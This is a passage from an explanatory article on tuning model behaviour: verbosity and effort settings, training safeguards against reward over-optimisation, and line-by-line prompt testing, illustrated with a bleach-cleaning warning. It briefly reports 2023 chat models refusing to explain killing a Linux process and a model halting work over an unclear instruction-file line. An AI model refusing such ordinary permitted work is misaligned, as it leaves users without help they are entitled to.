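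Explicit rules still have advantages. A program can check whether a comment exceeds one line, but a person has to judge whether a comment matches the surrounding code. An auditor can also read a rule and find the answers that broke it. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that stating requirements makes behaviour more predictable. After they controlled for conflicts between requirements, the rate at which a model met a requirement had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.8 percent when the prompt stated the requirement and 7.9 percent when it didn't. If a single failure could injure someone, a developer may reasonably accept a few unnecessary warnings for that consistency.

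Companies face the same choice when they describe how their models should behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement and keeps firm rules for a few cases. Both companies want their models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording. A model should therefore read "be concise" as a request to save the reader's time, so it could still include a warning.

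Publishing how a model should behave doesn't guarantee that the trained model will behave that way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may stop work early because of an unclear or conflicting line in an instruction file. OpenAI recommends stating that the user's instructions take precedence over such files. It also suggests having the model quote the line that made it stop, so that the developer knows what to correct.

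### Verbosity and effort settings

Developers who use OpenAI's models can set *verbosity* to low, medium or high. *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the setting as a hint to be more or less expansive, and OpenAI's help pages say it doesn't impose a hard limit. A separate setting caps the number of tokens. A cap doesn't make the model plan a shorter answer, so it can cut off the end, which in the 68-word bleach answer includes the warning about toxic gas. There is no setting for a minimum length.

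Effort settings control how much work the model does. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a trade-off between thoroughness and the number of tokens Claude uses. Low effort suits simple, high-volume work, and higher levels suit difficult reasoning or long programming tasks. Claude app users can also choose a level, though Anthropic warns that higher effort takes longer and uses up their allowance faster.

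Anthropic cautions that Claude Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at the maximum effort level, and that the extra tokens may bring diminishing returns. At the two highest levels, it advises developers to start with a cap of 64,000 tokens so that the model has room to reason and act. With a small cap, a developer could pay for a long piece of reasoning and never get the answer.

Verbosity and effort settings serve different purposes. Someone who wants a one-line answer to a difficult calculation should ask for low verbosity and leave the effort high. Lowering the effort might also shorten the answer, but partly because the model would do less work on it. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March and reversed the decision after complaints, which illustrates the risk.

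Neither setting lets a developer cut pleasantries while keeping warnings. OpenAI therefore recommends using verbosity to set the default level of detail and the prompt to specify content that a particular task needs. It also advises developers moving to GPT-5.6 to compare their current effort level with the next one down. These recommendations come from the companies that sell the models, and the documentation includes no measurements of how each verbosity level affects accuracy or omissions.

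### Safeguards in training

Before retraining a model to remove a habit, a developer should check that training caused it. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert argues that such refusals also reflected how companies deployed the models, including their system prompts. A developer can easily test the system prompt's effect by asking the same question without it. Lambert adds that models with extensive preference training can be hard to change, so it is often better to start again from a model without it.

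If training is necessary, the most common safeguard is a penalty on drift from the starting model. For each answer that the model writes during training, a program compares its probability under the current model, p, with its probability under the starting model, q. It then subtracts

λ × ln(p/q)

from the reward, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, this is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

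Suppose λ is 0.1. If an answer's probability has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. If it has risen from 40 to 50 percent, the penalty is about 0.02. The penalty therefore makes it harder for a rare phrase to become common just because the reward model scores it highly. But it makes it just as hard for the model to start giving a useful warning that it rarely gave before.

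There is some evidence that the penalty protects quality. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone, removing the penalty made answers worse on two of their three datasets. However, Lambert points out that a stronger penalty can also slow training, and he considers some over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model. OpenAI added a second safeguard for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. It kept training the model to predict ordinary text, to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

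Another safeguard is *early stopping*, which means ending training when further increases in the reward no longer improve the answers. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows what to look for. The researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the language model against one reward model and used the other only as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

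A second reward model can reveal errors that only the first one makes, but not errors that come from the raters, such as a preference for long answers. New human ratings of the model's latest answers are a better test, especially if the raters check for accuracy and missing warnings separately.

Ratings are also expensive. A developer needs nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent against the previous version, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Checking ten stages of training would take nearly 8,000. If the developer then keeps the stage with the highest rating, that rating will probably be a little too high, because the top score is likely to have benefited from chance. Collecting new ratings for the chosen version would correct for this.

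Developers can also *cap* a measure, so that a model gains nothing by improving it beyond a certain point. Suppose the reward is a quality score minus 0.01 for every word in the answer. The 23-word bleach answer loses 0.23 and the 6-word one loses 0.06, so the longer answer gets a higher reward only if its quality score is more than 0.17 higher. A reward model that undervalued the warning could easily add less than that for it. If the penalty applies only to words after the sixtieth, the 68-word answer loses 0.08 and the other two lose nothing. The 23-word answer then gets a higher reward than the 6-word one if the warning raises its quality score at all.

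Training experiments offer some support for caps. Yoon and colleagues got better answers by rewarding suitability only within a set range than by rewarding it without limit, and the length budget in *LACONIC* mostly preserved accuracy. But a cap can't protect qualities that the reward doesn't measure.

### When the model changes

An instruction often corrects a habit of one model that the next model may not have. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5, so telling it to "be concise" may make its answers too brief. But OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted answers, so a developer who deleted the instruction for GPT-5.6 might want to restore it for Astra.

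Suppose "be concise" cuts a model's answers by about two-thirds. It would shorten the 68-word bleach answer to about 23 words, which would satisfy the developer. If the next model gives the 23-word answer by default, the same instruction could cut it to about 8 words, leaving little room for the warning. A 60-word limit would have shortened the first model's answer and left the second's unchanged. Real models won't shorten answers by a constant proportion, but the example gives another reason to prefer limits.

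Deleting every old instruction isn't safe, because a new model can stop meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Yang and colleagues examined updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. When a prompt left a requirement out, 5.9 percent of updates lowered the rate at which the model met it by more than 20 percent. Drops of this size were nearly twice as common as for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made it 48 percent less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. The researchers recommend keeping a full list of requirements, including those the prompt doesn't mention, and testing all of them whenever the model changes.

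### Testing a change line by line

A developer can test what an instruction does by removing it, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the answers. OpenAI recommends doing this with one group of instructions at a time. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a similar procedure. It adds, removes or replaces a single concept in a prompt, measures the effect on the output, and summarises which kinds of edit matter. Adding irrelevant quantities to mathematics problems made GPT-5 less accurate but hardly affected o4-mini or two Gemini 2.5 models, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

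For the cleaning assistant, a test of the 60-word limit could have the following steps:

1. Collect a few hundred real questions, including some that need a warning and some that contain a mistake.
2. Generate answers with and without the limit, using the same model and settings.
3. Measure length, which the limit should change.
4. Measure what it shouldn't change, such as factual accuracy, necessary warnings, corrected mistakes and refusals. The person or model scoring the answers shouldn't know which prompt produced them.
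5. Count the questions on which each of these got better or worse, and read those answers.

Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the limit makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the limit removes a necessary warning from 12 answers and adds one to 3. The total number of warnings falls by only 9, but 12 of the 15 changes are for the worse. If the limit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5 percent of the time. The developer can also read the 12 answers that lost a warning, which may show that the limit is too tight or that the instruction about warnings is unclear.

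Measuring more traits catches more side effects, but also produces more false alarms. If a change affects none of ten independent traits, a developer who tests each at the 5 percent level still has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the test on new questions before acting on a surprising result helps rule out false alarms. New questions are also necessary after many rounds of editing, because a developer who keeps revising the prompt to do well on the same 200 questions is optimising for those questions.

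Removing lines one at a time can miss interactions between them. Suppose one line tells the model to mention dangers and another tells it to say what not to mix. Removing either may have no effect, because the other still prompts the warning about toxic gas. A developer who tested them separately could conclude that both were useless and delete them. The developer therefore also needs to test the shortened prompt against the full version, on the same traits.
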